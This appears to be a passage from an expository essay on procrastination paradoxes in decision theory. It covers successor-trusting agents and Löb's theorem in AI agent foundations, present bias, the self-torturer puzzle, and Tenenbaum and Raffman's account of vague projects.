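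"The world is never destroyed" is a Π₁ statement if the world is computable, because we can check each moment in turn. "Someone will eventually press the button" is not stated in this form. It says that the button is pressed on some day, and no finite run of days without a press refutes it. The agent therefore cannot use the argument for waiting. If it finds another proof that a later agent will press the button, then a later agent will do so, because the theory is sound. If it finds none, it presses the button itself.

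Fallenstein and Soares extend this to agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards. Suppose the reward uₜ on day t is between 0 and 1, and its weight γₜ is such that all the weights have a finite sum. The claim that action a is at least as good as action b concerns two infinite sums, but it is equivalent to the claim that, for all days M and N,

(a's weighted rewards up to day M) + (all the weight after day M) ≥ (b's weighted rewards up to day N).

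If a is at least as good as b, the inequality holds for every M and N, because we have given a the highest possible reward on every day after M and ignored b's rewards after N. Conversely, if the inequality holds for every M and N, then a is at least as good as b, because the bonus for a shrinks to zero as M grows. If the rewards, weights and total weight are computable fractions, a program can test the inequality for any M and N. The comparison is then a Π₁ statement, and an agent can trust its successor's proofs of it indefinitely.

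Such trust has limits. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) note in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that if we replace consistency with the stronger property of 2-consistency, no program can list an endless series of sufficiently strong, 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. Each of Fallenstein's theories is also slightly weaker than the one before, although by a standard measure of mathematical strength the series eventually stops losing strength.

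The workshop post *Vingean Reflection* describes three tasks that remain difficult even for agents that avoid both endless waiting and the Löbian obstacle:

- **Using a notebook.** An agent runs out of memory and writes down a statement it has proved. A week later it can infer that it once proved the statement, but not that the statement is true.
- **Imitating a copy.** An agent with a hard decision to make sees that an exact copy has already made the same decision. It would save time to do what the copy did, but the agent cannot trust the copy's proof.
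- **Leaving itself alone.** An agent that must prove its future actions safe may prefer to destroy itself, because it cannot prove this about an unchanged version of itself. With an endless series of theories it can survive, but only by rewriting itself each time it examines its own code.

Weaver suggested that, in the notebook case, an agent could act on "I have proved φ" as if it were φ, without adding φ to its beliefs. A commenter objected to solving the imitation problem by trusting copies, because if an agent did whatever it learned it was going to do, anyone able to predict it reliably could make it do anything. In reply, the post requires that some copy has worked out the decision for itself.

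### Probabilities and reflective oracles

Replacing proofs with probabilities does not prevent procrastination. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to get around the Löbian obstacle is vulnerable to almost the same argument for waiting. So are agents that use a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a certain output, even if that program consults the oracle.

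Suppose there is one agent for each day, and each gets utility 1 if it or a later agent presses the button. Let qₜ be the oracle's probability that someone presses on day t or later. The agent on day t must press if qₜ₊₁ is below 1, and may press or wait if qₜ₊₁ equals 1. If some qₜ were below 1, then qₜ₊₁ would be below 1 too, since it leaves out one of the days. But then the agent on day t would press, which would make qₜ equal to 1. So qₜ must be 1 on every day, and every agent is free to wait. If they all wait, the oracle's answers are still consistent, because they only have to satisfy qₜ = qₜ₊₁.

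One proposed solution is to require a continuous utility function, so that events in the distant future make little difference. Suppose each day of delay multiplies the value of a press by 0.99, and let vₜ be the agent's estimate, on day t, of what it will get. If all the agents wait, consistent estimates must satisfy

vₜ = 0.99vₜ₊₁ = 0.99²vₜ₊₂ = 0.99³vₜ₊₃ = …

No estimate can exceed 1, so vₜ is at most 0.99ᵏ for every k, and must be 0. The false belief therefore no longer satisfies the equation. The agent presses at once, because pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.99. But this solution changes what the agent wants, so it does not help an agent that is indifferent to delay, or one that thinks no finite lifespan for civilisation is almost as good as endless survival.

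### Too much self-trust and too little

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when an expected utility maximiser would leave its later self as it is. In the paper, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the chance. The paper studies *updateless* agents, which do whatever they would have wanted to commit to before learning anything about their situation.

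If such an agent chooses a complete policy at the start, and its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because a policy that prescribes the modified behaviour from the beginning has the same effect. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent has already worked out everything its later self will do. They want results that satisfy what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which allows for successors whose particular choices the agent cannot predict.

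An agent that chooses one action at a time comes closer to this, but may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a green and a red button twice, with no memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be green with probability p, green has an expected payoff of 10p dollars and red 5(1 − p) dollars, so it chooses red whenever p is below 1/3.

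Demski and colleagues sketch a proof that, without such coordination problems, this agent has no reason to modify itself either. They assume, among other things, that the agent expects its later choice to be at least as valuable as the best option it can now identify. They concede that this is a strong assumption, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. An agent can also meet this assumption by overrating its later choices, as the agent with the button does. So the result concerns whether an agent will keep its decision procedure, not whether its confidence in that procedure is justified.

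An agent can also trust itself too little. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers an agent that uses a reflective oracle to predict its own actions and plans only one step ahead. It wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but it is unsure whether it would choose to swim or sink once in the water. Suppose reaching the island is worth 1, staying put 0.9 and drowning 0. The agent jumps only if it is more than 90 per cent confident that it will swim. If it starts out less confident, it stays put and never discovers that it would have swum.

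Wyeth's agent would cross if it planned the whole trip and assumed that it would follow the plan. But then it could not allow for anything that might interfere with its actions. For example, a robot cleaning up a nuclear site should avoid a room where radiation can corrupt its memory, because it should expect to misbehave there. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough self-trust acts almost optimally, but later found an error in the proof and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

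### What the agent gets wrong

The swimmer stays on the island because it underestimates its later choices, while the agent with the button waits because it overestimates them. In both cases, the utility function ranks the outcomes correctly. Pressing the button now is worth 1, the most any policy can be worth, so the numbered argument against expected utility theory does not apply here, just as it did not apply to Demski's button.

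An agent without a utility function could make the same mistake. It would only need to be indifferent between pressing the button early and pressing it late, prefer both to never pressing it, and believe that a successor will press it. That belief is false, and the agent in Fallenstein and Soares's example has enough information to see why. Each successor runs the same program in the same situation, so if the agent waits now, they will all wait.

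The agent can make this correction only because it can predict exactly what its successors will do. An agent that builds a more capable successor usually cannot predict its actions this way, so it has to rely on general reasons for trusting the successor's judgement. Löb's theorem limits which reasons it can have, whatever its utility function.

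## Procrastination over a finite time

Procrastination with a deadline requires preferences that change over time, form a cycle or are incomplete, because otherwise an agent with finitely many options has a best one and no reason to abandon it. Many people seem to have such preferences without being obviously irrational, so the objection to expected utility theory might not depend on infinity.

In everyday procrastination, delay makes things worse. Heath and Anderson, in *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, define it as putting off an unpleasant task while knowing that it will be worse later and having reason to expect regret. By this definition, someone who leaves the dishes until the food hardens is procrastinating, but the owner of the EverBetter Wine is not, because her wine keeps improving.

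### Present bias

Economists often explain such behaviour by present bias, a tendency to give the present extra weight compared with every later time. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, use a simple model. If a person will receive utility uₜ in week t, and the last week is T, then in week t they value what lies ahead at

uₜ + β(uₜ₊₁ + uₜ₊₂ + … + u_T).

The number β is at most 1. If β = 1, there is no bias. If β = 1/2, everything after this week counts half as much. The full model also includes exponential discounting, which we leave out here.

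In their main example, someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss the film showing that day. The films get better each week, so the cost of writing the report rises from 3 to 5, 8 and 13. The report brings the same benefit whenever they write it. With β = 1/2, the costs look like this:

| Deciding in | Cost of writing in week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
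| Week 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Week 2 | – | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Week 3 | – | – | 8 | 6.5 |
| Week 4 | – | – | – | 13 |

A person without present bias writes the report in week 1. A biased person who does not foresee the bias waits, because writing it in week 2 seems to mean a loss of only 2.5. In week 2 the loss is 5 and the loss from writing it in week 3 looks smaller, so they wait again. They wait once more in week 3 and end up missing the best film.

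A person with the same bias who foresees it uses backward induction. They know that in week 3 they would put the report off until week 4. In week 2 they would therefore be choosing between a cost of 5 now and an apparent cost of 6.5 in week 4, so they would write the report immediately. Knowing this, they wait in week 1 and write it in week 2.

Foresight doesn't always help. Suppose the person instead has a coupon for one of the four films. Without bias, they would wait for the best film, worth 13. Someone who doesn't foresee the bias gives in at week 3, because a film worth 8 now beats one that seems worth 6.5. Someone who foresees this knows that in week 2 they would take the film worth 5, because waiting would only get them the week-3 film, which would then seem worth 4. In week 1, the week-2 film seems worth 2.5, so they choose the worst film, worth 3. They would do better if they could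 bind themselves to wait.

None of this violates the axioms of expected utility theory at any one moment. In week 1, the biased person ranks the Saturdays in a complete and transitive order, with week 2 best and week 4 worst. The negatives of the costs in the table's first row are a utility function for that ranking, and the person can rank lotteries by their expected utility. The second row gives another utility function, which reverses the order of weeks 2 and 3. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow this change because they concern preferences held at a single time. The person who writes the report in week 4 also mispredicts their own future behaviour, like the agent who waits because it wrongly trusts its successors to press the button.

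*Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) shows that adding a better option can make this mistake more harmful. Suppose someone gives the future half the weight of the present, and does not foresee that they will still do so later. They can sort out their savings quickly, with effort that has a disutility of 3, and gain a benefit of 4 a week for the rest of the year. Waiting a week makes the disutility seem 1.5 smaller but loses benefits that count as 2, so they do the job at once. A thorough job would have a disutility of 20 and bring a benefit of 10 a week. Waiting makes that disutility seem 10 smaller and loses benefits that count as only 5, so they always plan to do it next week. If both jobs are available early in the year, they choose the thorough one because it is worth more overall, and keep putting it off. O'Donoghue and Rabin also prove that people who underestimate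 their future bias toward the present, however slightly, will procrastinate severely in some situations.

Predicting one's own behaviour can be difficult even for someone who tries. In *Rational procrastination*, Schwarz imagines a professor who would rather play a computer game than make an overdue phone call. He does better to play now if he expects to make the call this afternoon, but to call now if he expects never to make it. As he reaches for the phone, however, he gains evidence that he would also call this afternoon, which makes playing look better again. Under causal decision theory, he never settles on either option, like the man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo. Under evidential decision theory, he should call, provided that always being productive is better than never being so.

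### The self-torturer

Preferences that never change can also lead to disaster over a finite time. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, describes a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0, which is off, to 1,000, which is agony. Each week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently turn it down. He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next setting and the money. Yet he would rather be at 0 with nothing than in agony with $10 million. His preferences therefore form a circle:

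0 ≺ 1 ≺ 2 ≺ … ≺ 1,000 ≺ 0.

No utility function fits these preferences, because the utility of setting 0 would have to be higher than itself. The self-torturer therefore challenges the claim that a utility function can represent a rational agent's preferences, whereas the button with rising rewards challenged only the claim that a rational agent must maximise.

The money pump gives us a reason to call circular preferences irrational, but this circle comes from ordinary attitudes to money and pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Quinn compares this to eating, where one more bite gives us pleasure and won't make us look fatter, but very many bites will.

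Unlike Eve, the self-torturer has a last choice, so he can use backward induction. Suppose he prefers the higher of two settings when they are fewer than 300 apart, and the lower one otherwise. At 999 he would go on to 1,000. From any setting above 700 he would also continue to 1,000, but at 700 he would stop, because 1,000 is 300 away. From any setting between 401 and 699, he would therefore continue to 700, and at 400 he would stop. By the same reasoning, he would stop at 100, so if he starts at 0, he goes to 100 and collects $1 million.

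This saves him from agony, but strangely, he would stop at 200 instead if the dial had another 100 settings at the top, even though he never gets near the top in either case. He also still prefers 101 to 100, and refuses it only because he expects he would then go on to 400.

### Vague projects

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), blame expected utility theory instead of the self-torturer's preferences. They argue that any solution should respect a principle they call Non-Segmentation. Under this principle, a rational self-torturer must stop before the last setting when he faces the whole series, but he may, and perhaps must, accept the money when he faces any single choice in isolation.

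To support the second half, they describe Barry, who has chronic back pain as bad as the pain at some setting on the dial. Scientists offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. Accepting seems reasonable whatever setting his pain matches. They also imagine a self-torturer with amnesia, who at each stage blames an old injury for his pain and expects no further offers. He seems rational even if he ends up in agony. A self-torturer who remembers everything would not, even though both face the same pairs of settings.

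Tenenbaum and Raffman explain the difference by the man's wider aims. He wants a life relatively free of pain, which is a *vague project*, one with no definite point at which it succeeds or fails. Their main example is writing a book. An author puts down the newspaper and goes back to work, although they would rather read another article. Reading it would not have stopped them from finishing the book, but an author who read another article whenever they preferred to would never finish.

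Someone who needs milk and has passed six of the seven shops selling it on their way home must stop at the seventh. For someone writing a book, no single hour of work is essential in this way, because no exact amount of work is just enough.

On this account, a vague project creates one requirement and many permissions. The author must write enough over the whole period, and most of the time they may write even though they would prefer to do something else. The self-torturer must stop before the pain becomes unacceptable, and may stop at various settings even though he prefers the next one. Barry has no such permission to refuse the money, because he faces only one offer and accepting it does not threaten his aim of a life without much pain.

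Tenenbaum developed the idea into a general theory in the 2020 book *Rational Powers in Action*. In *Precis of rational powers in action*, Tenenbaum writes that many theories of rationality start from instantaneous choices between sharply defined outcomes and treat extended action as an afterthought. The book starts instead from long-term ends whose content is partly open. In *Rational Powers in Action I* (2021), a post introducing the book, Tenenbaum makes the stronger claim that these are the only ends we have.

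### Is there a best place to stop?

Expected utility theorists can reply that neighbouring settings do differ slightly in pain. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, whose argument Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss, imagine the self-torturer trying the settings in different orders and describing each one. He describes 0 and 1,000 differently, so somewhere between them he must use some descriptions more often at one setting than at the next. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next 4 per cent. He should then expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, even if he cannot feel the difference on any one occasion.

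If pains and payments can be added up, at least one step must make him worse off. Suppose he gains 100 units of value from the $10 million and loses 1,000 from the agony. Over a thousand steps, he gains an average of 0.1 units per step and loses an average of 1, so he loses more than he gains on at least one step.

Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that the man may care only about how he feels at the moment, not about how he would describe the setting at other times. They also object that if some setting is best, a person offered only the next step should refuse it, just as they would in the series. Barry would then have to turn down $100,000 to avoid a difference he cannot feel.

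Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, defends the orthodox theory by comparing the puzzle with the paradox of the heap, or *sorites*. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet if it never did, five grains would be a heap. Most theories of vagueness hold that one grain does make the difference, although it is unknowable or indeterminate which. Elson argues that "turning the dial is always worth it" is also false, though just as tempting as the claim that one grain never makes a difference.

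To see why, Elson first makes the man's utilities precise. Each payment adds 5 units, and the badness of the pain grows by about a third with each setting. Rounded to one decimal place, the totals are:

| Setting | Utility of the money | Badness of the pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 45 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 16 | 80 | 97.3 | −17.3 |

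The best setting is 10. A real person's preferences are less exact, so there is instead a zone of settings that might be best. Every setting outside the zone is definitely worse than some setting inside it, so the man should stop somewhere in the zone, and it doesn't matter where.

We can represent such a person with a set of utility functions, as we did Kay. If the functions peak at various settings from 8 to 12, he cannot rank 8 against 12, but he ranks both above 100. His preferences are then incomplete but not circular. But to accept this description, we must deny that he really prefers each setting to the one before.

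*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) questions whether people have the aims that Tenenbaum and Raffman attribute to them. Less pain is better at every level, so our interest in avoiding it doesn't require a vague line between acceptable and unacceptable pain. It would likewise be strange for an author to aim for a vaguely sufficient book instead of wanting a better book sooner. This objection seems right about pain, but less clearly right about someone who only wants to finish a book and might not mind whether it takes two years or three.

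Elson admits that the sorites argument does not cover steps that are truly imperceptible. If pain is bad only because of how it feels, and the next setting feels the same, it is hard to justify refusing the money. So the argument works best for a version of the puzzle in which each step hurts a little more. Tenenbaum and Raffman think that version is just as puzzling, since most people would accept a very slight pain for a large sum but would not accept agony for any sum.

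### Why the circle is tempting

A defender of transitivity also has to explain why the self-torturer's preferences seem so reasonable. Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, discuss arguments in which one more repetition always seems to do almost no harm. Part of the explanation may be a rule of thumb by which people tend to ignore a respect in which two options are nearly alike when the options clearly differ in another. Settings 50 and 51 feel alike, so the man looks only at the money, but settings 0 and 1,000 differ greatly in both pain and money, so he weighs both. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example* uses the same rule, together with research on how people evaluate painful episodes, to explain circular preferences about pains of different intensity and length.

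If people follow this rule, they would be confident that Barry should take the money even if the tiny difference in pain mattered. Their confidence would therefore be weaker evidence against expected utility theory, though the rule does not show that the difference matters.

Tenenbaum and Raffman give another case where nothing is imperceptible or vague. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent risk of starting a cancer. Many people think the pleasure of one cigarette is worth the risk, but the pleasure of a lifetime of smoking is not. If every cigarette is equally pleasant and the smoker's preferences stay fixed, expected utility theory supports smoking either every cigarette or none. Tenenbaum and Raffman find it implausible that rationality rules out smoking a few and then quitting.

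A numerical example makes the theory's conclusion easier to accept. Twenty cigarettes a day for 27 years is about 200,000. If each has a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing cancer, the total chance is about 63 per cent. Suppose the smoker thinks this risk outweighs the pleasure of all 200,000. The first cigarette brings an average share of the pleasure but more than an average share of the risk, because later cigarettes add no risk if an earlier one has already caused cancer. So the first is not worth smoking either. Someone who enjoys the first few much more than the rest can still smoke those and quit. The same reasoning applies to a parent who skips the child's car seat on a short trip. If the time saved over a thousand such trips would not justify the risk, it is hard to see why the time saved on one would.

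### Bad patterns without bad choices

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne held that Eve cannot be irrational if each of her choices is rational, because she never chooses the pattern as a whole. Tenenbaum takes the opposite view in *The Vice of Procrastination*, which describes activities where a set of choices can be irrational to make together even though none would be irrational alone. Someone who wants to eat healthily can have a large brownie just because they feel like it. They don't need a rule about when exceptions are allowed, and if their diet turns out healthy, and not by accident, they have done nothing irrational. If it doesn't, they have failed, even if we cannot point to the brownie they should have refused.

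Under expected utility theory, a pattern of choices can also be irrational, since a complete policy has an expected utility. But in a finite problem, we can always trace the fault to a single choice. In Elson's example, a shepherd will get 200 units if he builds a cairn, a pile of stones to mark a path, before nightfall. He needs 15 stones, and each takes half an hour, during which he gives up 4 units of television. With ten hours left, he should watch television for two and a half hours and then build, which gains him 200 − 60 = 140 units.

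Suppose he follows a policy of never lifting a stone. Each refusal looks sensible, because one stone is useless if he is not going to add the others. But under this policy he would also refuse the last stone if 14 were already in place, losing 200 units to save 4. The policy therefore includes a bad choice, even though he never gets far enough to make it. Eve has no last piece, so we cannot trace her disaster to a bad choice in this way.

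If it is vague how many stones make a cairn, no stone is clearly the last one he needs. If the vagueness is a kind of ignorance, he can still use the theory. Suppose he thinks the required number is equally likely to be anything from 11 to 20. Each stone from the eleventh on raises his chance of success by 10 percentage points, which is worth 20 units, and laying it loses him only 4, so he should start at once and lay 20. These probabilities make less sense if there is no hidden number. Elson would say that some stone still makes the difference but that it is indeterminate which, and he grants that the argument depends on this kind of view. Tenenbaum and Raffman say instead that no single stone is necessary, so only the day's work as a whole can be at fault.

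Their view gives the shepherd little help in deciding when to start. Some philosophers would tell such an agent to make a plan and keep to it. Michael Bratman, for example, thinks a self-torturer who plans to stop at setting 25 should do so, because if he abandons this plan he can expect to continue to the last setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he might stop at 26 instead, with more money and no noticeable extra pain, and that this does not seem irrational. They compare him to someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web, and who normally returns to work in time without having decided in advance exactly when. White (2017) argues that both approaches are incomplete in important ways.

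Tenenbaum's theory also does not say how to balance conflicting aims. *Rational Powers in Action IV* describes a devoted singer who takes up marathon running and finds that training spoils the singing. The singer cannot coherently keep trying to sing as much as possible and run as well as possible, and so must revise at least one of these ends. According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, instrumental reasoning may not determine how.

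*Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, a more recent paper sympathetic to choice theory, develops this point. It argues that anyone who rejects the theory must still explain what a fully rational self-torturer should do and why, and what rationality is if the theory is wrong. It credits Chrisoula Andreou's book *Choosing Well* with a systematic attempt to answer both questions.

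The two sides give the self-torturer much the same advice. Tenenbaum and Raffman tell him to stop at any setting where both the money and the pain are acceptable, and Elson tells him to stop anywhere in the zone that might be best. They disagree about Barry. If his pain is already past that zone, he should refuse the injection under a version of Elson's theory in which every step hurts slightly more, but Tenenbaum and Raffman tell him to take the money.
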